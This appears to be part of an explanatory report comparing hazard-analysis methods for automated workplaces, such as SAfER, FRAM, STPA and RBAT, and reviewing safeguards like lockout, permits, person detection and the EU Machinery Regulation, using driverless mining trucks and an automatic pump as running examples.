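Compliance is the most useful of the seven for finding unmonitored interactions, because the team must consider a person who makes no mistake. A fitter who follows the job sheet exactly will open the housing of a stopped pump that can restart at any moment. Imitation could reveal the same hazard if a new fitter learns the job from someone who has never locked off the power. SAfER is therefore best at exposing interactions of information, where someone makes a sensible choice from what they can see but doesn't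 know what the automation will do.

### A field task at a coal plant

Hassall and colleagues held one of their workshops on a hypothetical coal preparation plant, which sizes and washes coal before loading it onto trains. Operators run the plant from a remote control room, but other workers still go into the plant to inspect and clean equipment, clear blockages, take samples and do maintenance. According to the workshop's written scope, the control room operators do not have a full picture of what is happening on site.

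Suppose a field operator has to isolate a conveyor (cut off its power and lock it off) before working on it. In the first part of the SAfER table, the team listed confirmation that equipment is isolated before anyone enters the area. They also listed any bypasses or manual functions in use on related equipment, and who has physical or remote access. One suggested improvement was a log of who is using the control system and what they are doing.

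In the second part, the team considered an operator who goes to the wrong machine. In paraphrase, the entry reads:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Arbitrary choice |
| Possible action | The operator goes to the wrong machine to confirm its status. Often the person is new and doesn't want to sound stupid, but a misunderstood message, similar equipment numbers or a lack of refresher training could also be to blame. |
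| Consequences | Longer downtime, or the operator isolates the wrong machine and works on a live one |
| What the design should do | Prevent this |
| Improvements | Refresher training; clear names and numbers; different colours for twin systems; a record in the computer of what should be isolated, so that the control room can check |

The table shows a conflict between two views of which conveyor is isolated. The operator has locked off conveyor 1, mistaking it for conveyor 2, and reports that conveyor 2 is isolated. The control room has no reason to doubt this. The control system could then start conveyor 2 in its normal sequence while the operator is working on it. A screen might show that conveyor 1 has lost power, but someone would have to compare that with the job to notice the mistake. The last improvement in the table would allow the control room to make that comparison.

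An FMEA could also include "operator isolates the wrong conveyor". SAfER adds the reason for the error, which affects the choice of remedy. If a new worker isolates the wrong conveyor because they are embarrassed to ask, an "if in doubt, ask" rule would do little, but painting the two conveyors different colours would help.

Strictly speaking, this isn't an unmonitored interaction, because the operator makes a mistake. The compliance row might have produced a better example, but the team left it blank, along with three of the other six rows. The timetable allowed only 75 minutes to introduce SAfER and apply it, and none of the three workshops finished the analysis.

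The hazards the team had listed that morning suggest what might have gone in the compliance row. At this plant, driverless trucks tip coal into a bin without needing the plant's permission. Suppose a worker has to go underneath the bin, and the written procedure stops the plant's own machinery but not the trucks. The worker could follow every step and still be hit by falling rock. The SAfER table does include a way to stop the trucks when someone is near the bin, but the team had already discussed this danger under two other methods that day, so the idea can't be credited to SAfER alone.

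### Ordinary variation that adds up

Analysts can use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) without looking for an error. Erik Hollnagel, who devised FRAM, argued that accidents can come from the same everyday adjustments that usually make work succeed. Patriarca (2021) presents FRAM as one of two methods typical of resilience engineering, which studies how complex systems of people and technology behave and stay safe.

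The analyst first lists the functions that people and machines perform, and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and whatever controls it. The analyst then describes how each function's output normally varies, for example by being late or imprecise, and traces how that variation affects the functions that depend on it. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor or reduce the variation that matters. This produces a diagram of linked functions and an account of how they could combine badly.

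For the strainer, the functions would include people drawing water, the controller starting the pump, and the fitter cleaning the basket. Cleaning has the precondition that the pump stays off. In a complete FRAM model, every precondition must be the output of another function, but no person or device at this site ensures that the pump stays off. An analyst could find this gap just by checking the diagram.

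The risk also depends on how the job and the pump's schedule vary. Suppose the pump normally starts every two hours and cleaning takes three minutes. If the fitter arrives at a random time while the pump is off, and each run is short, the chance of a start during the job is about 3/120, or 2.5%. If the debris is stuck and the job takes ten minutes, the chance is about 8%. If people are washing down the site, so the pump starts every 20 minutes, the chance is 15% for the usual three-minute job. If both happen on the same day, it is 10/20, or 50%. Neither a stubborn strainer nor a busy washdown would seem like an emergency, but together they make a start during the job 20 times as likely.

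FRAM is usually qualitative, so the analyst would describe this combination without calculating its probability. The analyst would still need to know that jobs sometimes take three times as long as planned, which won't be in a procedure and which workers may not volunteer.

### Breaking links between people and machines

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) represents work as three networks: the tasks, the people and machines that communicate, and the information they use. In its "broken-links" version, the analyst removes one link at a time and asks what would happen if the information it carries never arrived. This produces a list of the links whose loss would be dangerous, so the method is good for finding places where safety depends on a single message.

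At the Arkansas reactor, for example, the analyst could remove the link between the technician and the control-room operator. The control rods would then stay in automatic, and no other link would stop the technician from starting the calibration. In the real event, the message got through but the two misunderstood each other, so the analyst would also have to consider garbled messages.

But the broken-links method only lets an analyst break links that are already in the network. The fitter and the pump controller exchange no information, so the analyst would have to notice the missing link while drawing the network. The method is therefore better at finding fragile monitoring than at finding places with no monitoring.

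The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (NET-HARMS) begins with a hierarchical task analysis, which the analyst turns into a network of related tasks. The analyst then checks each task against a list of possible failures, such as leaving it out, doing it at the wrong time or passing on the wrong information. In a second pass, the analyst asks how each failure would affect the linked tasks. This produces a list of risks within tasks and a list of "emergent" risks between them.

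In the Western Australian collision, an analyst might have identified in the first pass that someone could forget to put up a sign at the new junction. In the second, the analyst might have identified that a water-cart driver might not know an oncoming truck was about to turn. NET-HARMS suits cases like this, where an omission in one group's work endangers another group later. But it still starts from a task that someone does badly or not at all. If the mine's procedures had never called for a sign, the analyst might have had no such task to examine.

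### Jobs that can't happen together

Offshore oil and gas platforms often use a matrix of permitted simultaneous operations. Planners list activities along both the side and the top, then mark each pair as permitted, permitted under certain conditions, or prohibited. Supervisors consult the matrix before allowing a job to start. Some versions also include bad weather and safeguards that are out of service. The matrix is good at exposing conflicts over space and energy, such as a crane lifting a load above workers.

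It can also expose unmonitored interactions if the planners list automatic actions alongside jobs. For example, a platform's fire pumps draw in seawater and can start automatically, which could endanger a diver near the intake. The planners could prohibit diving there unless the pumps are in manual mode.

This remedy can create a new hazard. Before the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, the North Sea platform's crew had switched its fire pumps to manual to protect divers. The pumps therefore couldn't start automatically after the first explosion, and nobody managed to reach them. The explosion might have disabled them anyway, but the switch to manual had left everyone else less protected. A planner who enters "fire pumps in manual" in the matrix as a condition should also enter it as an activity, and ask what else has to stop while the pumps are in manual.

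The matrix grows quickly. Twenty activities make 190 pairs, which a team could review in a few days, but they also make 1,140 groups of three. A two-way matrix can't show a conflict that arises only when three things happen together.

### Who does what on an automated ship

*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for automated and remotely controlled ships that was developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. It combines hazard analysis with function allocation, the division of work between people and machines. RBAT starts from the ship's mission rather than a worker's task, but the team has to decide whether a person or a machine does each part of the work before it looks for hazards.

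The method has 19 steps. The team first breaks the mission into phases, such as arriving in port, and then into operations, such as docking. Operations require control actions, such as adjusting the ship's speed. The team assigns each control action to one "agent", either a person or a piece of software. If two agents seem to share an action, the team usually splits it further. The team also lists the other people and systems that each action depends on.

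Next, the team applies guide words similar to those in STPA. Under "not provided", for instance, a ship might fail to slow down in port and hit the dock. The team records possible causes, the conditions that would allow an accident, and the worst outcome. One of the six categories of cause is "systemic failure", in which no individual component has failed. Kvinnesland and colleagues say that teams can typically cover systemic failures in the same scenario as broken hardware. This saves time, but a team could complete the row while thinking only about a broken thruster.

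The team then lists up to four safeguards for each scenario and records who or what supervises each one. A person may watch continuously or wait for an alarm, or software may supervise. The fourth option is "no supervisory control", meaning that no person or software is responsible for monitoring the action. This is close to the definition of an unmonitored interaction, though a person assigned to watch the pump might still not know that the housing is open.

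RBAT has strict rules about what counts as supervision. An agent can't supervise its own actions, and the team can't count more safeguards than there are independent ways to detect the problem. In one example, a ship sets out without a valid voyage plan and could run aground. The team proposes three safeguards but counts only two, because the same fault might disable both the first and the third.

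To rate the risk, the team considers how bad the accident could be, how often the ship is exposed to the conditions necessary for it, and how effective the safeguards are. The team does not usually estimate the probability of the initial failure. *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) lists this as one of the method's strengths.

The team also checks whether the supervision is realistic. Suppose one operator on shore supervises two ships, and both enter port at the same time. The operator can't watch both continuously, so the team may no longer be able to rely on safeguards that require continuous watching. The company could schedule the arrivals at different times, or design safeguards that need a person only when an alarm sounds. This check reveals the work that automation passes back to people. It would also suit mines where one controller supervises many driverless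 trucks.

### What these methods cost

All these methods depend on people who know the work. An analyst needs to see how workers do a job at night or when they are short of staff, and the workers have to trust the analyst enough to describe their shortcuts. With a new system, nobody has done the work yet, so the team has to imagine it or draw on work at a similar site. The Queensland workshops relied on volunteers who could spare a day, and Hassall and colleagues acknowledge that this biased their sample towards people interested in the subject.

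The results also depend on the analyst's judgement. Two analysts may split the same task differently, and one may stop before reaching the step that matters. In RBAT, the level of detail can change the risk rating, because a broad function takes the rating of its most critical part. A safeguard qualifies if the team applying the method feels confident that it meets all the criteria, so an optimistic team could accept one that a cautious team would reject.

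These methods can produce a very large number of entries. RBAT has eight guide words and six categories of cause, which make 48 combinations for each function, so a ship with 50 functions would have 2,400. Kvinnesland and colleagues tell teams to merge equivalent scenarios and not to elaborate those that have no effect on safety. This helps but requires more judgement. SAfER's seven strategies, considered in normal and abnormal conditions, give at least 14 entries per task, and the version used in Queensland had no column for ranking them. Participants gave SAfER the highest overall rating of the four methods, but most did not see it as a risk assessment process as such. Hassall and colleagues recommend adding risk rankings to SAfER and combining it with other methods.

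Companies can limit the work by using these methods selectively. *An approach for the assessment of safety risks* (Tiusanen, 2014) studied four projects involving automated ore transport and container handling. Two of them used operating hazard analysis, which examines operating and maintenance tasks, in addition to HAZOP and a preliminary hazard analysis.

Another option is to analyse only tasks in which an error could cause a major accident. This keeps safety-critical task analysis manageable at a large plant, but it would probably exclude the strainer, which can injure only one person at a time. To find this kind of hazard, a company would also have to include minor jobs that bring people within reach of equipment that can start by itself.

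## Which method finds the most, and how would anyone know?

Of these methods, STPA has the best claim to finding the most hazards, but that claim rests mainly on one experiment with students, who were looking for software requirements rather than dangers to people at work. A larger problem is that nobody knows how many hazards there were to find.

### The Queensland workshops

The coal-plant workshop in the previous section was the last of three that Hassall and colleagues ran in 2021 for a University of Queensland study, all partly or wholly online. The other two covered driverless haulage at a surface mine and automated longwall mining, in which a machine cuts coal from a long underground face. In each one-day workshop, eight or nine participants from industry applied four methods to a hypothetical mine or plant, always in the same order: HAZID, FMECA, SAfER and STPA.

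Participants then rated each method from 1 (very hard or very ineffective) to 5 (very easy or very effective). The last column combines their answers to the three questions about effectiveness:

| Method | Ease of learning | Identifying threats | Judging their magnitude | Choosing actions | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.71 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
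| SAfER | 3.50 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 4.13 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 3.83 |

SAfER narrowly came first overall and for identifying threats. Eight people rated SAfER and STPA on threats, giving them totals of 34 and 33, so a one-point change in one person's rating could have produced a tie. The abstract reverses two of the results, listing HAZID as the most useful method for identifying threats and SAfER as the best for judging magnitude.

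The ratings come from only two of the workshops, because nobody collected the final surveys after the haulage workshop, and Hassall and colleagues aren't certain why. The ratings are also opinions, mostly from people who had never used SAfER or STPA before the workshops, and someone can find a method enlightening without finding more hazards with it. Counting the hazards wouldn't have helped much either, since the teams ran out of time and left several tables unfinished.

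The fixed order is another problem. By the time a team reached STPA, it had already discussed the same site using three other methods, so it knew the site better but was probably tired.

The haulage team also went into the workshop with a scope document that listed people approaching stopped driverless trucks as a known risk. The HAZID table includes a truck that moves off as someone approaches. In the FMECA, someone fails to pause the truck or pauses the wrong one. In the STPA, a driver doesn't suspend the truck before walking up to it. The SAfER table lists the truck's mode as something people need to monitor. Hassall and colleagues observed that the four methods identified similar information, which isn't surprising if the team knew the main dangers from the start.

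The HAZID did find one cause in which nothing breaks. After recovering from an exception, a truck usually travels some distance before it can recognise obstacles again. A simple method can evidently find this kind of hazard if a participant knows how the trucks behave.

### Did the participants agree?

Hassall and colleagues also measured how much participants agreed, using the Shannon entropy ratio, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when equal numbers choose each of the five options. A lower ratio therefore means more agreement, but their report contradicts itself on this point. On the question about magnitude, they write that STPA had the highest ratio "and thus the most consensus", although its ratio of 0.56 was the lowest of the four.

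They make a similar mistake when they multiply each method's ratios for ease of learning and overall effectiveness, and call the product "relative consensus". SAfER has the highest product, at 0.59, and HAZID the lowest, at 0.26. By their own definition, participants agreed most about HAZID and least about SAfER.

Even when read correctly, the ratio is weak evidence for a method. Before the longwall workshop, the four people who rated STPA's effectiveness all chose the middle option, probably because they hadn't used it. Their ratio was 0, meaning perfect agreement. The ratio also ignores how far apart the answers are, so a group split evenly between "very ineffective" and "very effective" gets 0.43, the same as a group split evenly between two neighbouring options.

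Because STPA often had low ratios, Hassall and colleagues suggest that it might overtake SAfER with more data. But the published figures for identifying threats imply that seven of the eight people rated STPA "somewhat effective" and one "very effective". For SAfER, three chose "very effective", four "somewhat effective" and one the middle option. Broad agreement that STPA is somewhat effective is no reason to expect its average rating to rise with more data.

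### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had a more careful design. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, applying each method to a different system so that no group analysed the same system twice. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The three systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students received two hours of training in each method and didn't know the hypotheses.

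Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted software safety requirements, meaning conditions that the software must meet for the system to be safe:

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took longest but produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA, and the differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. This is evidence for STPA, but it comes from only three group reports per method. STPA's lead over FMEA is also much smaller when counting types of requirement instead of individual requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based the types partly on a list of control flaws by Leveson, who developed STPA, which may have favoured STPA.

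"Recall" here is each method's share of all the requirements the students reported, whereas it normally means the share of everything there was to find. The three figures add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total counts duplicates separately. If all three methods had found the same ten requirements and missed a hundred others, each would apparently have scored 33%.

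The experiment therefore can't show how much STPA missed, or whether it found everything that FMEA did. It also included no maintenance crew or plant operators, and students with two hours of training may use a method quite differently from an experienced team.

### Two analyses of one factory process

In the part of the MIT study described earlier, a team used STPA to analyse motorised vehicles in a real aircraft factory. *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017) compares that team's results with those of a team that had used the industry's standard task-based risk assessment on the same process a few months before. In the standard assessment, a team lists the tasks, names the hazards in each, rates them and chooses protective measures.

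The task-based team averaged 12 people and listed 500 hazards across 53 tasks. Peper gives no such count for STPA, but compares the kinds of measures the two teams proposed:

| Kind of measure | Task-based assessment | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Design the hazard out | 4% | 14% |
| Engineering controls, such as guards and interlocks | 34% | 57% |
| Administrative controls, such as training and warnings | 62% | 29% |

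Safety engineers generally prefer the measures at the top of this list because they depend less on people's behaviour, so STPA appears to have done much better. But the STPA percentages could come from as few as seven proposals, split one, four and two. Some of the difference may also be due to how the measures were counted. The comparison counts every measure the task-based team attached to a hazard, so "training" could appear repeatedly, whereas for STPA it counts recommended changes to the system as a whole.

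The task-based assessment also took much longer, at about 1,000 working hours compared with 300 for STPA. Twelve people met for three eight-hour days, and two people finished the work over two more, which comes to only about 320 hours. The rest presumably went to preparation or other work. Without those hours, the two methods would have taken about the same time.

Leveson supervised the thesis, and Peper knew which team had used which method. The STPA team could also use the earlier results when it narrowed down its list of hazards. However, STPA should have been at a disadvantage because its facilitator was a new employee, while a company expert led the task-based assessment.

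The most useful result concerns the quality of the findings. The task-based team gave "unexpected movement" as a cause more than 70 times, and in one case the proposed measures included standing clear of the movement. Peper points out that it's hard to stand clear of something that moves unexpectedly. A similar team looking at the strainer might well write "unexpected start" and recommend training. It would have named the hazard without working out that a low water level starts the pump. In a tally of hazards, this entry would count the same as one that explained the danger.

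Other comparisons are even weaker. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 case study of aircraft wheel brakes in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards that the standard aerospace process had omitted. The result is plausible, but it comes from the people who developed STPA. Kaber and Zahabi (2016), in *An Enhanced Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method*, compared their own method with a version of FMEA for human error by listing what each worksheet contains. Theirs covered all 15 items and the other covered nine, but adding a column to a worksheet can raise this count without helping anyone find more hazards.

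### Measuring against an unknown total

There are three possible substitutes for a complete list of hazards: comparing independent teams, planting known hazards in a design, and waiting for accidents.

The first borrows a technique biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams each find 40 hazards, and 20 of them appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so one might guess that it has found half of all hazards. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. Together the teams have found 60, so about 20 remain.

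This works only if the teams are independent and all hazards are about equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 80 hazards, 40 obvious and 40 obscure, and that each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. Each team would still find about 40, but about 33 would be on both lists, giving an estimated total of just under 50. Together the teams would have found about 47, so they would think they had nearly finished, with about 33 hazards still undiscovered. Unmonitored interactions are likely to be among the obscure hazards, so this technique is probably least reliable where people need it most. A small overlap shows that the search is incomplete, because both teams must have missed a lot, but a large overlap doesn't show that it is complete.

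Somebody also has to decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. In the haulage workshop, "person approaches truck and truck moves off" and "select wrong truck" could count as one hazard or two, and the choice would change the estimate.

If researchers plant hazards in a test design, they know how many there are to find. For the pump, they could describe the automatic restart in the control documents and the strainer job in the maintenance documents, then see which teams connect the two. This would directly test whether a method finds unmonitored interactions. Researchers could also count false alarms, which the other two approaches don't measure well. But they can plant only hazards they have already thought of, and a method that finds those may still miss stranger ones. Basing the planted hazards on little-known accidents would help, provided the teams didn't recognise them.

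A good trial would also be large. If one method led teams to a particular hazard 50% of the time and another did so 70% of the time, researchers would need about 90 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Planting several hazards in each design would reduce the number of teams needed, but not in proportion to the number of hazards, because a good team would probably find most of them.

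Later accidents are the most convincing evidence that an analysis missed something. The explosion at the Californian sterilisation plant, for example, exposed a gap in the earlier hazard review. But accidents can't show what share of hazards a method finds, because if a team finds a hazard and the company fixes it, no accident follows to be counted. A lack of accidents is also weak evidence that an analysis missed nothing, since a hazard that causes one accident every 50 years on average has about an 82% chance of causing none in the first ten. Near misses happen more often and so provide evidence sooner, but only if people notice and report them.

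### One method or several?

Supporters of STPA can argue that a company should choose it and learn to use it well, since a team that uses one method repeatedly will get better at it. STPA covers broken parts as well as interactions, so a separate FMEA may be unnecessary, and it did best in the Stuttgart experiment. Peper adds that the task-based assessment suffers from combining several older methods, and that its long list of ratings is hard for newcomers to check or update. The Queensland workshops also show how little a team can finish with four methods in one day.

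The argument for using several methods is that each directs attention to different things. Hassall and colleagues found HAZID suited to a broad first look, FMECA to equipment failures, STPA to problems of control, and SAfER to how people make decisions. They recommend testing a hybrid that starts with a diagram of how people and systems interact, as in STPA. The team would then use HAZID for an existing system or an FMECA based on STPA for a new one, and finish with a version of SAfER that includes risk rankings. The proposal is reasonable, but it came out of the workshops and wasn't one of the methods they tried.

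How much a second method adds depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the first. If two methods each find 60% of the hazards and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 84%. If both miss the same 40%, the second adds nothing. The Queensland, Stuttgart and MIT studies don't report this overlap, so they don't show how much a second method would add.

Combining methods still seems better for automated workplaces, as long as the methods have different starting points. An STPA of the controller's commands and a study of how the fitter actually clears the strainer are less likely to miss the same hazards than a HAZOP and an FMEA of the same pump. The company should also give the second analysis to different people and withhold the first team's results until they have finished, because some of the apparent benefit of a second method may come from having a second team.

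## How are missed interactions caught during operation?

Even two careful analyses by separate teams can miss a hazard. The best protection is then one that works even if nobody predicted the accident. A padlock on the pump's power switch keeps the motor off whether the start command comes from a low water level, a mistaken button press or something nobody has thought of. Permits and reviews of changes are weaker because someone has to recognise the conflict, but they give people another chance to do so.

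### Isolation and lockout

If the fitter isolates the pump and locks it off, the controller can still send a start command, but the motor has no power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to provide a way to isolate a machine from all its energy sources. Isolators must be lockable if reconnecting the energy could endanger someone.

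Lockout fails when workers lock off the wrong machine, as in the coal-plant example, or overlook a second power supply. Raised loads and trapped pressure can also cause movement after the power is off. And some jobs need the power on, such as adjusting a machine while watching how it moves. For work with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the Regulation requires a mode that disables all other modes and, among other conditions, allows dangerous movement only while someone holds down a control. If the designer can't meet these conditions, other measures have to make the work area safe.

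A further problem with driverless trucks is that the isolator is on the truck, so workers have to walk up to the machine before they can lock it off. The two workers in the Western Australian near miss were in danger during that walk.

### A state in which people may approach

WorkSafe WA's report on the near miss, No. 286, therefore requires mines to make safe states "clearly defined and recognisable in the field". The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's code of practice, defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". This suggests asking what would happen around any stopped truck if the system carried on. A truck in exception mode may drive off. However, the code's definition also covers machines that are running, so a mine still needs its own rule about when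 someone may climb aboard.

A mode light shows the truck's mode but doesn't hold the truck in it, so the truck may change mode just after the worker looks. A mine could instead give the approaching worker a switch that holds the truck in suspended mode and prevents the control room from releasing it. If the switch's signal doesn't reach the truck, the truck won't show a confirming light, and the worker should stay away.

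Most of the report's other requirements concern people and procedures. Mines must base their boarding procedures on the manufacturer's recommendations, train and assess workers, and observe them at work to check that they follow the procedures. If staff may override safety controls manually, the mine must assess the risks. This matters because one contributory cause was that people could override functions meant as critical safety controls. But a crew may board a truck more carefully than usual while a supervisor is watching, then return to its usual habits on a night shift.

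WorkSafe WA also calls for robust communications networks, and for mines to consider "tele-remote" or "follow me" operation. With tele-remote operation, somebody drives the truck from a distance, so nobody has to board it. This would probably improve safety more than better training would, but it needs a working connection, which the truck may have lost. The two trucks in the near miss were still connected, so tele-remote operation might have worked there. The report lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board as a contributory cause, but none of the required actions mentions detection.

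### Permits to work

A permit to work authorises particular people to do a particular job on named equipment for a limited time, once someone has checked the precautions. It forces a pause before the job and gives the people running the plant a record of who is working where. But a paper permit has no effect on a controller. If a supervisor issues a permit for the strainer and nobody isolates the pump, the pump will still start when the tank runs low.

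Poor links between permits and operations contributed to the Piper Alpha disaster. During the day, workers had removed a relief valve from a pump. That night another pump failed, and operators who apparently didn't know the valve was missing started the first pump. The public inquiry concluded that the leak probably came from where the valve had been. An automatic standby start would have had the same result.

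A site can connect its permits to the control system so that a pump can't start while a permit for it is open. This would protect a fitter who forgot that the pump restarts automatically. It would not help if somebody entered the wrong pump number or closed the permit at the end of a shift while the fitter was still working, so the fitter should still use a lock. Permits also cover only the jobs that somebody thinks need them, and a site that exempts strainer cleaning from lockout will probably exempt it from permits too.

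### Detecting people near machines

A sensor that detects people can protect them without anyone knowing why they are there. It only has to keep a stopped truck from starting, but it has to detect a person in the path of a moving truck early enough for the truck to stop, which is harder, as the water-cart collision showed. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, to detect nearby people and obstacles, or to do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

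The Regulation also covers people already close to a machine when it starts. Either the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get away or stop it from starting. In the near miss, the two workers had only the warning.

A system that detects people by their electronic tags will miss a visitor without one, and dust or a large wheel can hide a person from a camera. If the sensors often stop the machine unnecessarily, workers may switch them off, as some did at the aircraft manufacturer in Peper's study.

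A detector can also fail without anyone noticing. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article, imagines a forklift whose AI system doesn't recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The system gives no warning and keeps no record that would explain the failure, but the driver brakes in time. A driverless truck lacks this backup. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to stop, or not start, when a component of a protective device is missing or has failed. That helps when a camera breaks, but the machine may not register a failure when a working camera's software mistakes a person for a shadow. Sites can look for such errors by regularly testing the system with a dummy.

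### Reviewing changes

A change to software, a route or a procedure can make an old analysis wrong. The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises mines to approve changes to an autonomous system's design or settings before making them, test the system afterwards and keep a log. Its list of risks includes failing to turn a "virtual intersection" into a physical one, the failure behind the water-cart collision. A review is most likely to catch this kind of problem if it includes both the person changing the software and someone who works near the machine.

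However, people submit only what they recognise as a change. If a site hires an extra washdown crew, the tank will run low more often and the pump will start more often, even though nobody has changed the pump, its software or the cleaning procedure. At the mine, deactivating a light vehicle probably seemed like routine housekeeping.

Logs are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software, and to allow a record of safety software versions to be kept for five years, so that authorities can check compliance. An investigator could use this evidence to find out when someone raised the level at which a pump starts, but the fitter would still need someone to tell them about the change beforehand.

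### How to monitor an assumption

Every hazard analysis rests on assumptions, and some become false after the analysis is finished. Leveson and Thomas recommend using these assumptions to identify early warning signs. The analyst writes down an assumption, chooses an observable sign that it no longer holds, and assigns someone to watch for that sign and respond to it.

At the mine, people believed that the trucks had lost communications and couldn't resume on their own. Had someone written this down beforehand, the mine could have monitored it as follows:

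| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A truck that stopped during a network fault is offline and can't resume by itself |
| Sign that it is false | The haulage system is still receiving messages from the truck |
| Person responsible | The control-room operator, before sending anyone out and again before deactivating any vehicle |
| Response | Suspend the truck, tell the crew to stay back until its lights confirm this, and report the false assumption |

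This check would probably have worked, because the mine later found that neither truck had lost communications. But the check can only confirm that a truck is online. If no message arrives, the truck may be offline or the control room's own receiver may have failed, so the crew should treat a silent truck as one that might move.

The response also has to be fast enough. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that people in a critical situation can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. Responding to a simple alarm might take much less time, but a truck can reach someone beside it within seconds. The operator therefore checks before the crew leaves. It would be safer still if the software blocked the release of any truck on the recovery list, with the operator's check as a backup.

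A mine can't do this for every assumption. Johnsen and Park warn about the workload from large numbers of alarms, and an operator who receives fifty warnings an hour may miss the one about the truck. The mine should start with assumptions that people are likely to get wrong and whose failure could kill someone. It also needs to name a deputy so that the check still happens when the person responsible is on a break. Even then, this method catches only assumptions someone has thought to write down.

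### Near misses and harmless faults

Near-miss reports can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down, as when a worker says "the truck moved and I thought it couldn't". The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code lists an uncommanded movement, such as a truck starting without an "all clear", as reportable under the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, but a truck that fails to start on command is not reportable.

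That distinction makes sense for a regulator with limited time, but a mine should record both. A truck that won't start puts no one at risk until someone walks over to find out why. The near miss began with two trucks that had stopped without hurting anyone. WorkSafe WA's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, a digest of reported incidents, gives as examples two rollovers, a rear-end collision and a vehicle that rolled backwards. An unexplained stop looks trivial next to these, and a busy crew may not report it.

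Repeated harmless faults can also make people less careful, as WorkSafe WA suspects happened at the mine. Suppose a truck starts during one recovery in 200, on average. A crew that has done 200 recoveries has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of never having seen it happen. Telling the crew to pay attention won't help for long. The mine could show them reports from other crews, or change the equipment so that their safety doesn't depend on their staying wary.

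People will report their own mistakes only if they don't expect punishment. Johnsen and Park recommend the "just culture" used in aviation, in which employers don't punish front-line workers for decisions that fit their training and experience, but still act on gross negligence. Otherwise, the worker who boards a truck without checking its lights might not report a near miss, and the next crew would learn nothing from it.

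### Current rules

The Western Australian code dates from 2015. It isn't law, but courts may use it as evidence of what is known about a hazard and how to control it. A mine can use another method if it is at least as safe. The code excludes remote operations centres, although someone there may be able to release a truck. WorkSafe WA, the regulator, last updated its web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, in February 2025. The page still refers to the 1994 Act, which Western Australia has since replaced with work health and safety law, so mines need to check their reporting duties under the new law. A separate WorkSafe WA code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, covers traffic plans, haul roads and mobile plant. Its page is dated August 2026.

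The EU Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers how manufacturers design and build machines, not how employers run permits or near-miss reporting. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a separate law of July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into this Regulation, through an act due by August 2028. Social Europe's article objects to the two-year gap this leaves.

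The Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. This condition would rule out both the pump accident and the near miss, but only if the manufacturer foresaw that someone might be cleaning the strainer or boarding the truck. Compliance therefore depends on the same hazard analysis that may have missed the problem.

The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant, and a machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts about dangers that need intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are allowed only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working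 area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

Read literally, the visibility condition applies to stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor who lost the camera picture could no longer stop the machine remotely. Another provision reduces this danger by requiring the machine to perform its safety functions by itself. But the Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent" and sets no limit on the number of machines per supervisor, so the function could be active on 25 trucks while the supervisor is looking at only one.

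## Do the same gaps appear where people supervise self-driving vehicles?

Similar gaps appear, although none of the three cases here exactly fits the definition of an unmonitored interaction. The person supervising a self-driving car may sit behind the wheel, or work hundreds of miles away and receive information from the car only when its software sends a request. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car warned its driver only a fifth of a second before it killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car moved off with a woman trapped underneath before remote staff could see what had happened. Two years later, driverless cars in the same city sent more requests for help than staff could promptly answer.

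### The test driver in Tempe

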